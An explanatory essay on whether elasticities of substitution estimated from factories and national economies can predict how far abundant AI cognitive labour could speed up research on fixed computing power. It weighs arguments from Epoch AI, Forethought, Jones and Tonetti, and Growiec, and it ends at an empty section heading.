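# Extrapolating substitution elasticities to input ratios far beyond historical experience

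## What an elasticity of substitution measures and what it means to extrapolate one

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a producer can replace one input with another, such as workers with machines. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, trace the idea to John Hicks in 1932 and to Joan Robinson, who arrived at it independently a year later. For most of its history, economists have used it to study growth, wages and the division of income between workers and owners of capital. People who forecast the course of AI now use it to estimate how much faster research would go if AI systems supplied a million times more thinking but the number of experiments stayed the same.

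The question matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A developer can copy an AI system cheaply, so thinking could quickly become abundant, while laboratories, equipment and computing power take longer to build. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of hardware. Whether that can happen depends partly on how far abundant thinking can make up for scarce experiments. Nobody has observed research at anything like that mix of inputs, so forecasters use formulas with elasticities estimated from factories and national economies.

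### A laboratory with two inputs

A hypothetical laboratory has 20 researchers and 20 instruments, each costing $100,000 a year, and produces 100 results a year. A production function gives the most output a producer can get from each combination of inputs. This laboratory's production function is 10 / (1/researchers + 1/instruments), which equals 100 at the present mix.

The laboratory could reach the same 100 results with 30 researchers and 15 instruments, or with 60 researchers and 12 instruments. A curve through all the combinations that give equal output is called an isoquant. This one has a floor at 10 instruments, because the laboratory needs more than 10 to produce 100 results, however many researchers the director hires.

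The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. With 20 instruments, a 21st researcher adds about 2.4 results a year and a 61st adds about 0.6, because each newcomer has less equipment to work with. An input's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it, at present one half for each input. If the laboratory minimises its costs, and if doubling both inputs would double its output (constant returns), an input's cost share also equals the percentage gain in output from one percent more of that input. One percent more researchers would therefore produce about half a percent more results.

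Now suppose the price of an instrument rises to four times a researcher's salary. The cheapest way to get 100 results is then 30 researchers and 15 instruments, for $9 million, where the old mix would cost $10 million. The relative price of instruments has quadrupled, and the ratio of instruments to researchers has halved. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a cost-minimising producer makes when their relative price changes by one percent. Here σ is one half, so for small changes, a one percent rise in the relative price of instruments lowers the ratio by half a percent. Instruments now take two thirds of the budget, up from one half, even though the laboratory has fewer of them. Whenever σ is below one, the input that has become more expensive takes a larger share of spending, and economists call the inputs complements. When σ is above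 one, that input takes a smaller share, and the inputs are called substitutes.

An equivalent definition uses the isoquant, whose slope at any point is the rate at which one input can replace the other without changing output. Miller (2008), in *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, defines σ as the percentage change in the input ratio for a given change in that slope. Miller also cites the economist Richard Nelson's interpretation, probably the most useful one for AI, that σ indicates how quickly diminishing returns set in as one input grows relative to the other.

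### The CES formula and its ceiling

The slope of an isoquant can change in all sorts of ways as a producer moves along it. Most forecasts assume a particular way, the CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution), in which σ is the same at every input mix:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the experimental input, which covers whatever research needs besides thinking, and L is cognitive labour, the thinking done by people or AI systems. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), K is computing power and Y is the pace of AI software progress. The substitution parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, so it is negative for complements, zero at σ = 1 and positive for substitutes. The weight α is between zero and one. If K and L are both set to 1 at today's mix, then Y is also 1 today and α is the experimental input's cost share today. As long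 as K stays at 1, L equals the input ratio, the amount of cognitive labour per unit of experimental input.

Economists' estimates mostly come from data that measure L in numbers of workers or hours. Forethought points out that these data contain nothing about workers who become cleverer or think faster, which is much of what AI would change. A "millionfold increase" in L therefore already assumes some way of converting quality and speed into an equivalent number of workers.

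The effect of raising L while K stays fixed depends on the sign of ρ. When ρ is negative, L^ρ is one divided by a positive power of L, so the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as L grows. Output then approaches [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ), which equals α^(1/ρ) times K. With K = 1, the ceiling is therefore α^(1/ρ), the multiple of today's output that is approached as cognitive labour grows without limit. The laboratory above is a CES producer with ρ = −1 and α = 0.5, so its ceiling is 2, and it could not exceed 200 results a year on 20 instruments however many people it hired. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes output as "bottlenecked by the scarcer factor".

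The ceiling depends on α as well as ρ, though forecasters tend to fix α at one half. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is about 20 if experiments account for 30 percent of today's costs, 5.7 if they account for half, and 2.4 if they account for 70 percent.

The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it divides by zero, but as ρ approaches zero it approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1−α). In this case, each input's share of cost is the same at every mix, and output has no ceiling as L grows. With α = 0.5 and K fixed, output grows as the square root of L, so every hundredfold increase in thinking makes research ten times faster.

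With ρ positive the L term comes to dominate, and output ends up growing in proportion to L. It would remain above zero even if K fell to nothing. Taken literally, research could then proceed with no experiments whatever, which is hard to believe of most sciences. (The literal reading of a negative ρ is about as strong, since it rules out any way round the need for experiments, however much thinking goes into finding one.)

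### A millionfold change

The following table gives output as a multiple of today's, with α = 0.5 and the experimental input fixed.

| ρ | σ | Twice the cognitive labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
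| +0.2 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 96 | 42,000 | none |

From the second row to the last, σ rises from 0.71 to 1.25, a modest disagreement by the standards of empirical economics. After a doubling of cognitive labour, it changes the predicted pace of progress by under four percent, which few data sets could detect. After a millionfold increase, it changes the pace by a factor of more than 7,000. If ideas do not get harder to find, a year of today's progress would take about nine weeks after that increase at ρ = −0.4, fifteen days at −0.2, and about twelve minutes at +0.2.

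A ceiling can also be too distant to matter. With ρ = −0.4, output reaches half its ceiling once cognitive labour has grown 17-fold. With ρ = −0.2, cognitive labour must grow 14,000-fold, and with ρ = −0.1, about 280 billion-fold. Showing that thinking and experiments are complements therefore does not establish that the ceiling would bind after a millionfold increase in cognitive labour, because that depends on how far σ is below one.

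The cost shares diverge just as widely. At the millionfold mix, cognitive labour has a cost share of 0.4 percent if ρ is −0.4 and 94 percent if ρ is +0.2. In the first case, another one percent of cognitive labour would add 0.004 percent to output.

All these figures are speeds, but how far research gets also depends on whether each advance makes the next one harder. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put a CES function inside a model of algorithmic progress. They find that when σ is below one, growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this condition fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. When σ is one or more, growth can explode even if ideas get somewhat harder to find. This is why so much of the argument is about whether σ is above or below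 one, although the table suggests that for any finite increase, how far σ is from one matters more.

### How economists estimate σ

The usual method relies on the behaviour of producers. One that minimises its costs will adjust its inputs until the ratio of their marginal products equals the ratio of their prices. Write w for the price of cognitive labour and r for the price of the experimental input. For a CES producer the condition is

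w/r = [(1−α)/α] × (K/L)^(1−ρ)

Since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln[α/(1−α)]

This is the equation of a straight line with slope σ. An economist collects input ratios and relative prices from many firms, industries or years, plots one logarithm against the other and measures the slope. Whitfill and Wu derive this equation for AI companies, with research computing power as K.

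The method needs more than prices and quantities. Gechert and colleagues give a version with a term for changes in how efficiently producers use each input. If instruments improve faster than researchers while their relative price is also changing, leaving out that term can cause technical progress to be counted as substitution. Another difficulty is what Chirinko (2008), in *[sigma]* describes as a "fundamental tension" between the short-run data that economists have and the long-run parameter they need.

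Even a perfect estimate of σ describes the isoquant only near the input ratios that producers chose. Each observed price ratio gives the slope at one point, and the regression estimates how the slope changes between those points. According to Forethought, the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies by only about a factor of two. A millionfold increase is twenty doublings, so extrapolating σ means assuming that the value measured over one doubling holds for the other nineteen. Forethought calls this "truly heroic". If σ is 0.71, the assumption also implies that the price of cognitive labour relative to experiments falls by a factor of about 250 million over the millionfold increase.

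Economists had little reason to worry about this, because they applied σ to small changes. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, works through Nelson's calculation for the United States between 1947 and 1960, when capital grew about three percent a year faster than the labour force. Changing σ from one to one half lowers predicted growth by a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nerlove replies that σ could matter much more over long periods, or when one input grows much faster than the other. At three percent a year, a millionfold change in the capital-labour ratio would take about 470 years.

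### Where the formula came from

According to Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought the CES function into general use and had an immediate effect on economic research. Nerlove mentions earlier uses by Solow and Trevor Swan in 1956, and possibly by Dickinson in 1954. The function was attractive because it let σ take any constant value and was still simple enough to estimate. The older standard forms fixed σ in advance, at zero for fixed proportions and at one for Cobb-Douglas.

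The four economists also had data from manufacturing censuses in nineteen countries. They related output per worker to wages, and if the logarithms of the two lie on a straight line, the CES function follows mathematically. That derivation assumes that σ is constant, and Chilarescu (2019), in *A Production Function with Variable Elasticity of Factor Substitution*, names this assumption as one of the formula's two weakest points. Formulas that let σ vary with the input mix have existed since the 1960s.

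International data cover a wider range of input mixes than a single industry does, but only if rich and poor countries are treated as points on one curve. Victor Fuchs repeated the 1961 regressions but allowed for a difference in level between two groups of countries. In Nerlove's comparison, this raises the estimate for dairy products from 0.72 to 0.90 and the one for grain and mill products from 0.91 to 1.32. Because the grain estimate is now above 1, it no longer implies a ceiling on output.

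Half a century of further work has not settled the value. Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates for capital and labour from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. After they corrected for publication bias (the tendency to publish significant results more often) and gave more weight to the methods they prefer, the figure fell to 0.3. In the CES formula with α = 0.5, an elasticity of 0.9 gives a ceiling of 512, while 0.3 gives a ceiling of 1.3.

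There are four views on what these estimates imply for research with abundant cognition. The first is that measured elasticities, most of them below one, are the best guide available and set a limit on what extra thinking can achieve. The second is that they reflect producers who have not had time to change their methods, and that substitution becomes easier once researchers reorganise their work. The third is that σ itself changes with the input mix, so no single value can hold at both today's ratio and a million times that ratio. The fourth and most sceptical is that existing estimates carry almost no information about takeoff, because nearly all of the change in input ratios would lie outside the data.

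## The case that measured elasticities limit what abundant cognition can achieve

The most direct statement of this view is in a few paragraphs of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an article from the research institute Epoch AI. The article argues that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, and that automated research will matter less than the heads of AI companies expect. A software intelligence explosion would contradict that forecast, so Epoch AI explains why it thinks one is unlikely.

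### From factories to AI research

Epoch AI's earlier estimates of how fast software ideas get harder to find imply that a self-sustaining acceleration would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But AI researchers also need experiments, which require computing power. Among the software fields Epoch AI compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each by a factor of three to four a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show how far extra researchers could have made up for fewer experiments. It also knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

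Epoch AI borrows an elasticity for AI research from elsewhere in the economy. Inputs there are commonly complements, and Epoch AI thinks this should shape expectations about AI research until better evidence arrives. Its example is the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated at 0.7. At that value, according to Epoch AI, a software-driven acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient.

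The article does not show the calculation, but Forethought reconstructs it from the CES ceiling. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, research could never go faster than about six times today's pace. At σ = 0.7 exactly, the ceiling is 5.0. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour would then bring research to 3.7 times today's pace, and a further ten-thousandfold increase would raise that multiple by little more than one. For the ceiling to exceed ten at σ = 0.7, experiments would have to account for less than 37 percent of today's research costs.

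Epoch AI's claim is about how far software improves, so it also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each 1 percent gain in software efficiency makes further gains β percent harder and lets the same hardware run 1 percent more AI researchers. If cognitive labour's cost share is 50 percent at first, the extra researchers raise research output by 0.5 percent. Progress accelerates only while that share is larger than β. At σ = 0.7, the share falls to 27 percent by the time software is ten times as efficient, so the acceleration ends before then unless β is below 0.27.

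Epoch AI's even odds for research without experiments correspond to a β of about one, at which the acceleration would not begin. With β above one half, progress would not accelerate at any σ up to one. The argument is therefore stronger than it looks from the ceiling alone, but much of its strength comes from β and would remain despite a fairly large error in σ.

### What the manufacturing estimate measures

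The estimate itself is a good one. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compare factories in places with different wages instead of relying on national time series, where technical progress can be mistaken for substitution. Local wages may depend on local technology, so the paper uses three sources of wage variation that should be independent of it, one of them based on how pleasant the climate is. Where labour is one percent more expensive relative to capital, a factory uses roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent more capital per worker.

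The manufacturing sector as a whole substitutes machines for labour more than its individual factories do. When wages rise, factories that rely heavily on machines can undercut the others, and customers move to them. This reallocation accounts for about a third of all substitution and brings the sector's elasticity to between 0.5 and 0.7. (Epoch AI cites the 2014 working paper, and its 0.7 is at the top of the published range.) The counterpart in research would be a shift towards questions that need few experiments.

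The ceiling comes from the CES formula, which Forethought added to make sense of Epoch AI's claim, and not from the estimate itself. Oberfield and Raval define the sector's elasticity as the first-order response of the capital-labour ratio to a change in relative prices, and they state that they "neither impose nor derive a parametric form for an aggregate production function". They also find that if the available technologies themselves respond to prices, the elasticity lies between their baseline and one. Forethought makes the related objection that long-run estimates are higher.

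Most estimates in the literature put σ below one. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combine 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They reject the Cobb-Douglas function throughout and put the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87. This range corresponds almost exactly to the range of ρ that Forethought discusses, −1.2 to −0.15.

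With α = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.8 at the bottom of that range and 103 at the top. Someone who accepts the measurements, the formula and the equal cost shares can therefore believe either that unlimited thinking would not quite double the pace of research or that it would speed research up a hundredfold. At the top of the range, a millionfold increase in cognitive labour gives a speed-up of about 46, far below the thousandfold speed-up under Cobb-Douglas. Research would still be faster than ever before by a wide margin, so "bottlenecked by experiments" can describe very different outcomes.

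### Weak links in the whole economy

Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, apply similar reasoning to economic growth in general. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a large set of tasks, which they combine with a CES function:

Y = [Σ αᵢYᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ below one

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy performs, and αᵢ is its weight. Either workers or machines can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Because it is below one, every task is essential, and output stays finite even if the economy performs an infinite amount of some tasks. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links.

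The model also has a feedback loop. A fixed share of output goes into research, which produces ideas that make machines more productive. Firms then give machines more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Since research uses the same output as everything else, automation also speeds up the production of ideas. The forecast depends on how much this loop can raise growth despite the tasks that still need people.

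Jones and Tonetti fit the model to the US private business sector since 1950, matching capital's share of income, which was 35 percent in 1950 and 42 percent in 2023, and the share of tasks that machines perform, which rose from 33 to 81 percent. Because no statistical office collects data on the task share, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks of each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one by a given year, a step they call "heroic". In the March 2026 version, the lower bound on how much faster machines improve than workers is 3.6 percentage points a year, but it drops to 0.1 if the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate.

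Jones and Tonetti take the value of σ from the literature rather than deriving it from this exercise. The January version used 0.5, a common choice in models of this kind. In March, they lowered it to 0.3, on the grounds that estimates for capital and labour are an upper bound on substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms can shift between tasks or give a worker's task to a machine, and the usual estimates include both responses. According to Peter McCluskey on the blog Bayesian Investor, a later version uses 0.2.

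The March figure of 0.3 is also the corrected average that Gechert and colleagues calculated for capital and labour. Part of their correction removes the influence of comparisons across countries. There is good reason to distrust those comparisons, because countries differ in much besides prices, but input ratios also vary most across countries. The March figure therefore reflects substitution over a comparatively narrow range of input ratios.

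### The computer as a test case

Jones and Tonetti draw evidence from computing, an input that did become abundant. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. An input whose share falls as it becomes cheaper and more plentiful is behaving as a complement. This is probably the best historical parallel to cheap cognition that anyone on this side of the debate has offered.

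But the fall is surprisingly small. If σ were 0.3 and computers performed a fixed set of tasks, a tenfold rise in computing power relative to output would have cut their share of income from 4.3 percent to 0.02 percent. With the same tenfold rise, the actual fall fits a σ of about 0.86, and a larger rise would put σ closer to one. Jones and Tonetti's model can account for the difference, because computers kept taking over new tasks, which raised their share while falling prices lowered it. This explanation seems right, but it also means that computing power grew enormously for decades without its share of income collapsing, because people kept finding new uses for it.

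### What the model predicts

With σ = 0.5, growth in the January version rises from 1.4 percent a year to 1.8 percent by 2040. Output per person is 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. Growth eventually explodes. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, puts infinite income about two centuries away if machines come to perform every task. For the first 75 years, the path looks much the same whether or not humans keep a few tasks forever.

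The March version, with σ = 0.3, lowers the gains to 3 percent by 2040 and 13 percent by 2060. It also adds a second scenario with the same σ, in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

How much of the difference between forecasts is due to σ, then? Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback loop with a number, Φ, and growth explodes even with a constant population if Φ is above one. Their approximation is

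Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1−σ)] / 3%

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 percent is the rate at which workers improve (a figure they chose "via introspection"), and 3 percent is the initial growth rate of the economy. With σ = 0.3, Φ is about 1 at the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent and about 2 at the computer industry's 4 percent. To get from 1 to 2 at the historical rate, σ would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.7. In this model, a dispute over how quickly machines take over tasks can therefore matter as much as the whole dispute over which published elasticity to believe.

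### Why a base rate might beat a guess

Epoch AI's argument and the weak-links model share the claim that anyone forecasting a world with a million times more thinking has to rely on evidence from other settings. A forecaster who assumes that σ is one or higher is extrapolating just as far as Epoch AI, and usually from fewer measurements. Epoch AI grants that its evidence is of low quality and that AI research could be an unusual case. It concludes only that a software-driven explosion should be considered unlikely by default, and that anyone who expects AI research to differ from the rest of the economy should explain why.

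People have also often underestimated the tasks that remain after a machine masters the most impressive one. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the Pentagon's research agency held a race for them in the desert.

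Epoch AI adds that libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment had already automated a good part of research without dramatically accelerating it. It wrote this in early 2025, when AI systems could do far less of a researcher's work, so the observation is weak evidence about what happens when they can do most of it.

The base rate is also less uniform than its defenders suggest. Oberfield and Raval list estimates of 1.25, from changes in capital prices across countries, and of 1.3 to 1.6, from the economist Thomas Piketty. At those values there is no ceiling. More importantly, almost all the evidence concerns σ over modest changes. A base rate for ceilings would need many cases in which one input grew by several orders of magnitude while the others stayed fixed, and computers are the only such case that Jones and Tonetti discuss. Forethought's objection that the extrapolation reaches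 too far starts from this same lack of evidence. Still, it is a reasonable first guess that inputs that are complements over modest changes will remain complements over large ones, and advocates of σ = 1 have no better data.

### Infinite software

The best-known result from this work is that infinite software would make the economy only 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti derive it the same way as the CES ceiling, by letting the amount of software go to infinity so that its term vanishes. If software's cost share today is s, the remaining terms add up to 1 − s of the original sum, so output rises by a factor of (1−s)^(1/ρ). Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so at σ = 0.5 (where ρ is −1) the factor is 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent.

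Jones presents it as a general rule that an infinite amount of any task raises output by that task's share. The rule holds only when the share is small and σ = 0.5. The following table gives the gain in output for other values and for finite increases in software.

| σ | Twice the software | 1,000,000 times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
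| 0.9 | 1.3% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 1.4% | 29% | 639% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 32% | no limit |

The last column assumes that σ stays constant as software grows to infinity, which simplifies the calculation but could never be checked. Output rises by 20 percent if σ is 0.9 and more than sevenfold if it is 0.99, yet the two values are almost impossible to tell apart when software only doubles. At σ = 0.99, nearly all of the gain comes after software has grown a millionfold.

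The middle column gives Jones and Tonetti more support. A million times more software raises output by between 1 and 32 percent for every σ in the table, because software's share is so small. Their point that software alone cannot transform the economy therefore does not depend much on the exact value of σ, provided that it is no higher than one. At σ = 1.2, the gain would be 170 percent.

If cognitive labour accounts for a third of the economy, infinite cognition raises output by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3, by half at σ = 0.5, and 38-fold at σ = 0.9. Slides by Jones and Tonetti label this result "Sensitive to σ". The same formula gives Epoch AI's ceiling for research, where α is one minus the cost share of cognitive labour. That share might be a half. The 2 percent figure therefore does not justify similar confidence about AI research, where the same formula and the same σ of 0.9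 give a ceiling of 512.

The slides also list two simplifications that the full model drops: software does a fixed set of tasks, and it has no effect on new ideas. These simplifications exclude most of what people expect from very good software. In the January version, a one-time 25 percent increase in research productivity raises the gain by 2040 from 4 percent to 22 percent.

### Two critics

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Coey points out that the model has a single stock of ideas that raises productivity on all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also cannot represent AI that improves AI in particular, because it does not distinguish between kinds of ideas. Coey also doubts that the parameters governing research would stay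 the same once AI can search and recombine earlier work.

Jones and Tonetti have a partial answer to the point about bottlenecks. Firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and the model assumes they automate those first, so the historical automation rate already reflects that effort. Coey's proposal to add a stock of digital workers would also change less than it seems to, because the model already lets machines fully replace workers within a task. Digital workers speed things up only where they can do tasks that machines otherwise could not, or where companies can build them faster than other capital.

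Two of Coey's objections are harder to answer. The first is that if people and AI systems do the bottleneck tasks together, better AI makes the remaining workers more productive, so the assumed improvement of half a percent a year is too low. The model can't represent this, because in it a machine either does a task or does not. The second is that AI could change how research works. The computer-industry scenario allows for faster progress, but its rate comes from another historical industry. Coey quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model, and concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

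McCluskey, on Bayesian Investor, accepts most of the framework but disputes the timing. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably perform some tasks for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. McCluskey argues that the elasticity "ceases to matter once the weak links are no longer human ...", and expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. McCluskey forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario from Jones's recent talks.

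This is correct within the model. If machines perform every task and the economy can keep building more of them, no input remains scarce and growth explodes whatever σ is. Jones and Tonetti include that case, so they disagree with McCluskey about robots and timing. But McCluskey also expects other weak links after 2030, such as energy, and σ would matter again for any that the economy could not expand quickly.

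The objection is weaker still against Epoch AI. In the Jones-Tonetti economy, human labour is scarce and machines multiply, whereas in a software intelligence explosion, cognitive labour multiplies and the stock of hardware is fixed. Automating the last human researcher removes Jones and Tonetti's bottleneck but leaves Epoch AI's hardware bottleneck unchanged. To get around the fixed stock of computing power, the automated researchers would have to find ways to learn more from each experiment or do without some experiments.

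## The case that substitution becomes easier once research is reorganised

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, expects automated researchers to reorganise research around abundant thinking, perhaps very quickly. Davidson points out that most estimates of σ describe what happens over about a year when a producer gets more workers but no more equipment. With more time, producers can adopt methods that suit the new mix, and longer-run estimates tend to be higher. Millions of AI researchers might therefore barely speed up progress when they first arrive, as Epoch AI argues. Once they had reorganised research, σ would be close to one and the hard ceiling would be gone. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could manage this in "days or weeks" where earlier producers needed years or decades, so an observer might never see the period of low σ.

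Davidson doesn't take the argument all the way to σ = 1. The note gives −0.2 to 0 as the most likely range for ρ, partly for other reasons, and tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. (Davidson defines one as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, in under a year and without new hardware.)

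### Short-run and long-run elasticities

Davidson takes the explanation from Chad Jones, who later built the weak-links model with Tonetti and has therefore supplied arguments to both sides. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, treats a production technique as an idea that works well at one mix of inputs and poorly at others. Substitution is hard while producers keep the same technique. If they expect to stay at a new mix, they look for a technique that suits it, and the long-run σ depends on how easily they can find one.

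The hypothetical laboratory has 20 researchers, 20 instruments and a σ of one half, and it produces 100 results a year. With 2,000 researchers and the same instruments, it would produce 198. If it also found a technique suited to 100 researchers per instrument, and σ between techniques were one, it would produce 1,000. An economist who measured σ in the first year would have inferred a ceiling of 200, which is the limit only for the old technique.

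Jones inferred indirectly that the long-run σ is exactly one. Growth in US income per person had shown no trend for 125 years, yet equipment had become steadily cheaper relative to consumer goods, which suggests that technical progress was making capital more productive as well as labour. According to a standard theorem, an economy can grow steadily under those conditions only if its production function is Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). Since direct estimates of σ are mostly below one, Jones proposed that they describe the short run.

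The direct evidence for a higher long-run σ is weaker than Davidson's summary suggests. Jones cites the economist Pol Antràs, who noted that estimates near one typically come from time series studies that ignore technical progress, which biases the estimates towards one. The range from Knoblach and colleagues is already a long-run range, and it excludes one. But its upper end allows a hundredfold speed-up, so reorganisation could matter a great deal even if σ stayed below one.

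### From rigid techniques to a flexible envelope

A laboratory can substitute between experiments and cognitive labour even if each of its techniques uses them in fixed proportions, with a σ of zero. Suppose a technique yields b results per experiment and a results per unit of cognitive labour. With K experiments and L units of cognitive labour, its output is the smaller of bK and aL, so once aL exceeds bK, more cognitive labour adds nothing to output. Jones compares discovering techniques to drawing balls from a hat, each marked with an a and a b. After N draws, the laboratory uses whichever technique yields the most at its current mix of K and L. Each technique's isoquant is a right angle, but the best techniques together form an envelope that bends much less sharply.

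The shape of the envelope depends on what is in the hat. Jones assumes that a and b follow independent Pareto distributions, in which the chance of a draw above x is proportional to x^(−t). Doubling x then cuts the chance by the same factor however large x already is. If both distributions have the same exponent t and a minimum value of 1, the expected number of techniques that yield at least Y is

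N × (K/Y)^t × (L/Y)^t

The output of the best technique is roughly the Y at which this number falls to one, which gives

Y ≈ N^(1/(2t)) × √(KL)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function with equal cost shares, and unequal exponents would give unequal shares. Hendrik Houthakker published a related result in 1955 for an industry of many firms with fixed proportions. In a simulation with 300 random techniques, Jones found that a 1 percent increase in capital per worker raised output per worker by 0.336 percent, where the theory predicts a third of a percent. Jones developed the model further in a 2005 paper.

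The derivation works only while Y is larger than both K and L. Beyond that point, the laboratory has no further techniques to switch to. Among any N techniques, one has the highest b, and a laboratory with unlimited thinking would adopt that one, after which more thinking would not raise output. If K and L both equal 1 today and K stays fixed, output follows the Cobb-Douglas function up to an input ratio of about N^(1/t) and is flat afterwards. For output to follow the function up to a millionfold increase in cognitive labour, a laboratory would need about a million techniques if t is 1 and a trillion if t is 2.

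Most of those techniques would be useless at the new mix. Jones proves that techniques suited to extreme mixes become rarer as a power of the input ratio. In the symmetrical case above with t = 1, one technique in two million suits a laboratory with more than a million times today's thinking per experiment. So a long-run σ of one requires continually drawing new techniques, and doing so far more often as the mix becomes more extreme.

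### Into the tail of the distribution

Growiec (2011), in *A microfoundation for normalized CES production functions with factor-augmenting technical change*, keeps most of this set-up but changes the distribution to a Weibull, whose upper tail is much thinner. The chance of a draw above x is now proportional to exp(−x^s), where s is a shape parameter. The best available combinations of a and b then satisfy a^s + b^s = constant. A producer with fixed proportions wants aL and bK to be equal, so a = Y/L and b = Y/K, and substituting these gives

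Y = constant × (K^(−s) + L^(−s))^(−1/s)

This is the CES function with ρ = −s, so σ is below one and the ceiling returns. If each technique allows some substitution of its own, with a parameter θ below zero, Growiec shows that ρ for the envelope lies between θ and zero. Choosing among techniques therefore always makes substitution easier, but never enough to reach σ = 1. At equal cost shares, the choice multiplies the ceiling by 2^(1/s). Growiec's model of research produces s = 1, which would double Epoch AI's ceiling from 5.7 to about 11.

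Growiec prefers the Weibull distribution because a technology usually combines many components that all have to work. If its productivity is that of its weakest component, then it is the minimum of many random draws, and such minimums approach a Weibull distribution even when the draws come from a Pareto distribution. In *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change* (2008), Growiec also found that even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn the Cobb-Douglas result. For example, the envelope can become CES with σ below one if techniques that get more from each experiment also tend to get more from each hour of thought, because lopsided techniques are then rarer.

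For a laboratory with a fixed number of experiments, the two distributions differ in practice in how much extra thinking it takes to get more out of each experiment. The table compares a Pareto distribution with equal exponents and a Weibull distribution with s = 1, with all figures as multiples of today's values.

| Results per experiment | Thinking needed per experiment (Pareto) | Thinking needed per experiment (Weibull) |
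|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| 1.9 | 3.6 | 19 |
| 10 | 100 | impossible |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | impossible |

The choice of distribution would hardly matter to a laboratory that wanted a fifth more from each experiment, but it would determine whether getting ten times as much was expensive or impossible. The theory therefore still requires extrapolation. Instead of assuming that σ stays constant over twenty doublings, forecasters have to assume that undiscovered techniques follow the same distribution far beyond any technique that anyone has used. There is bound to be little evidence about that part of the distribution, because researchers have had no reason to look for methods that need a million times as much thinking per experiment.

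Growiec's argument seems persuasive for techniques that fail if any part fails, as in much of laboratory biology. It's less obviously right for AI research, where a single change to a training method sometimes helps on its own. But nobody appears to have measured the distribution for either field.

### How long reorganisation would take

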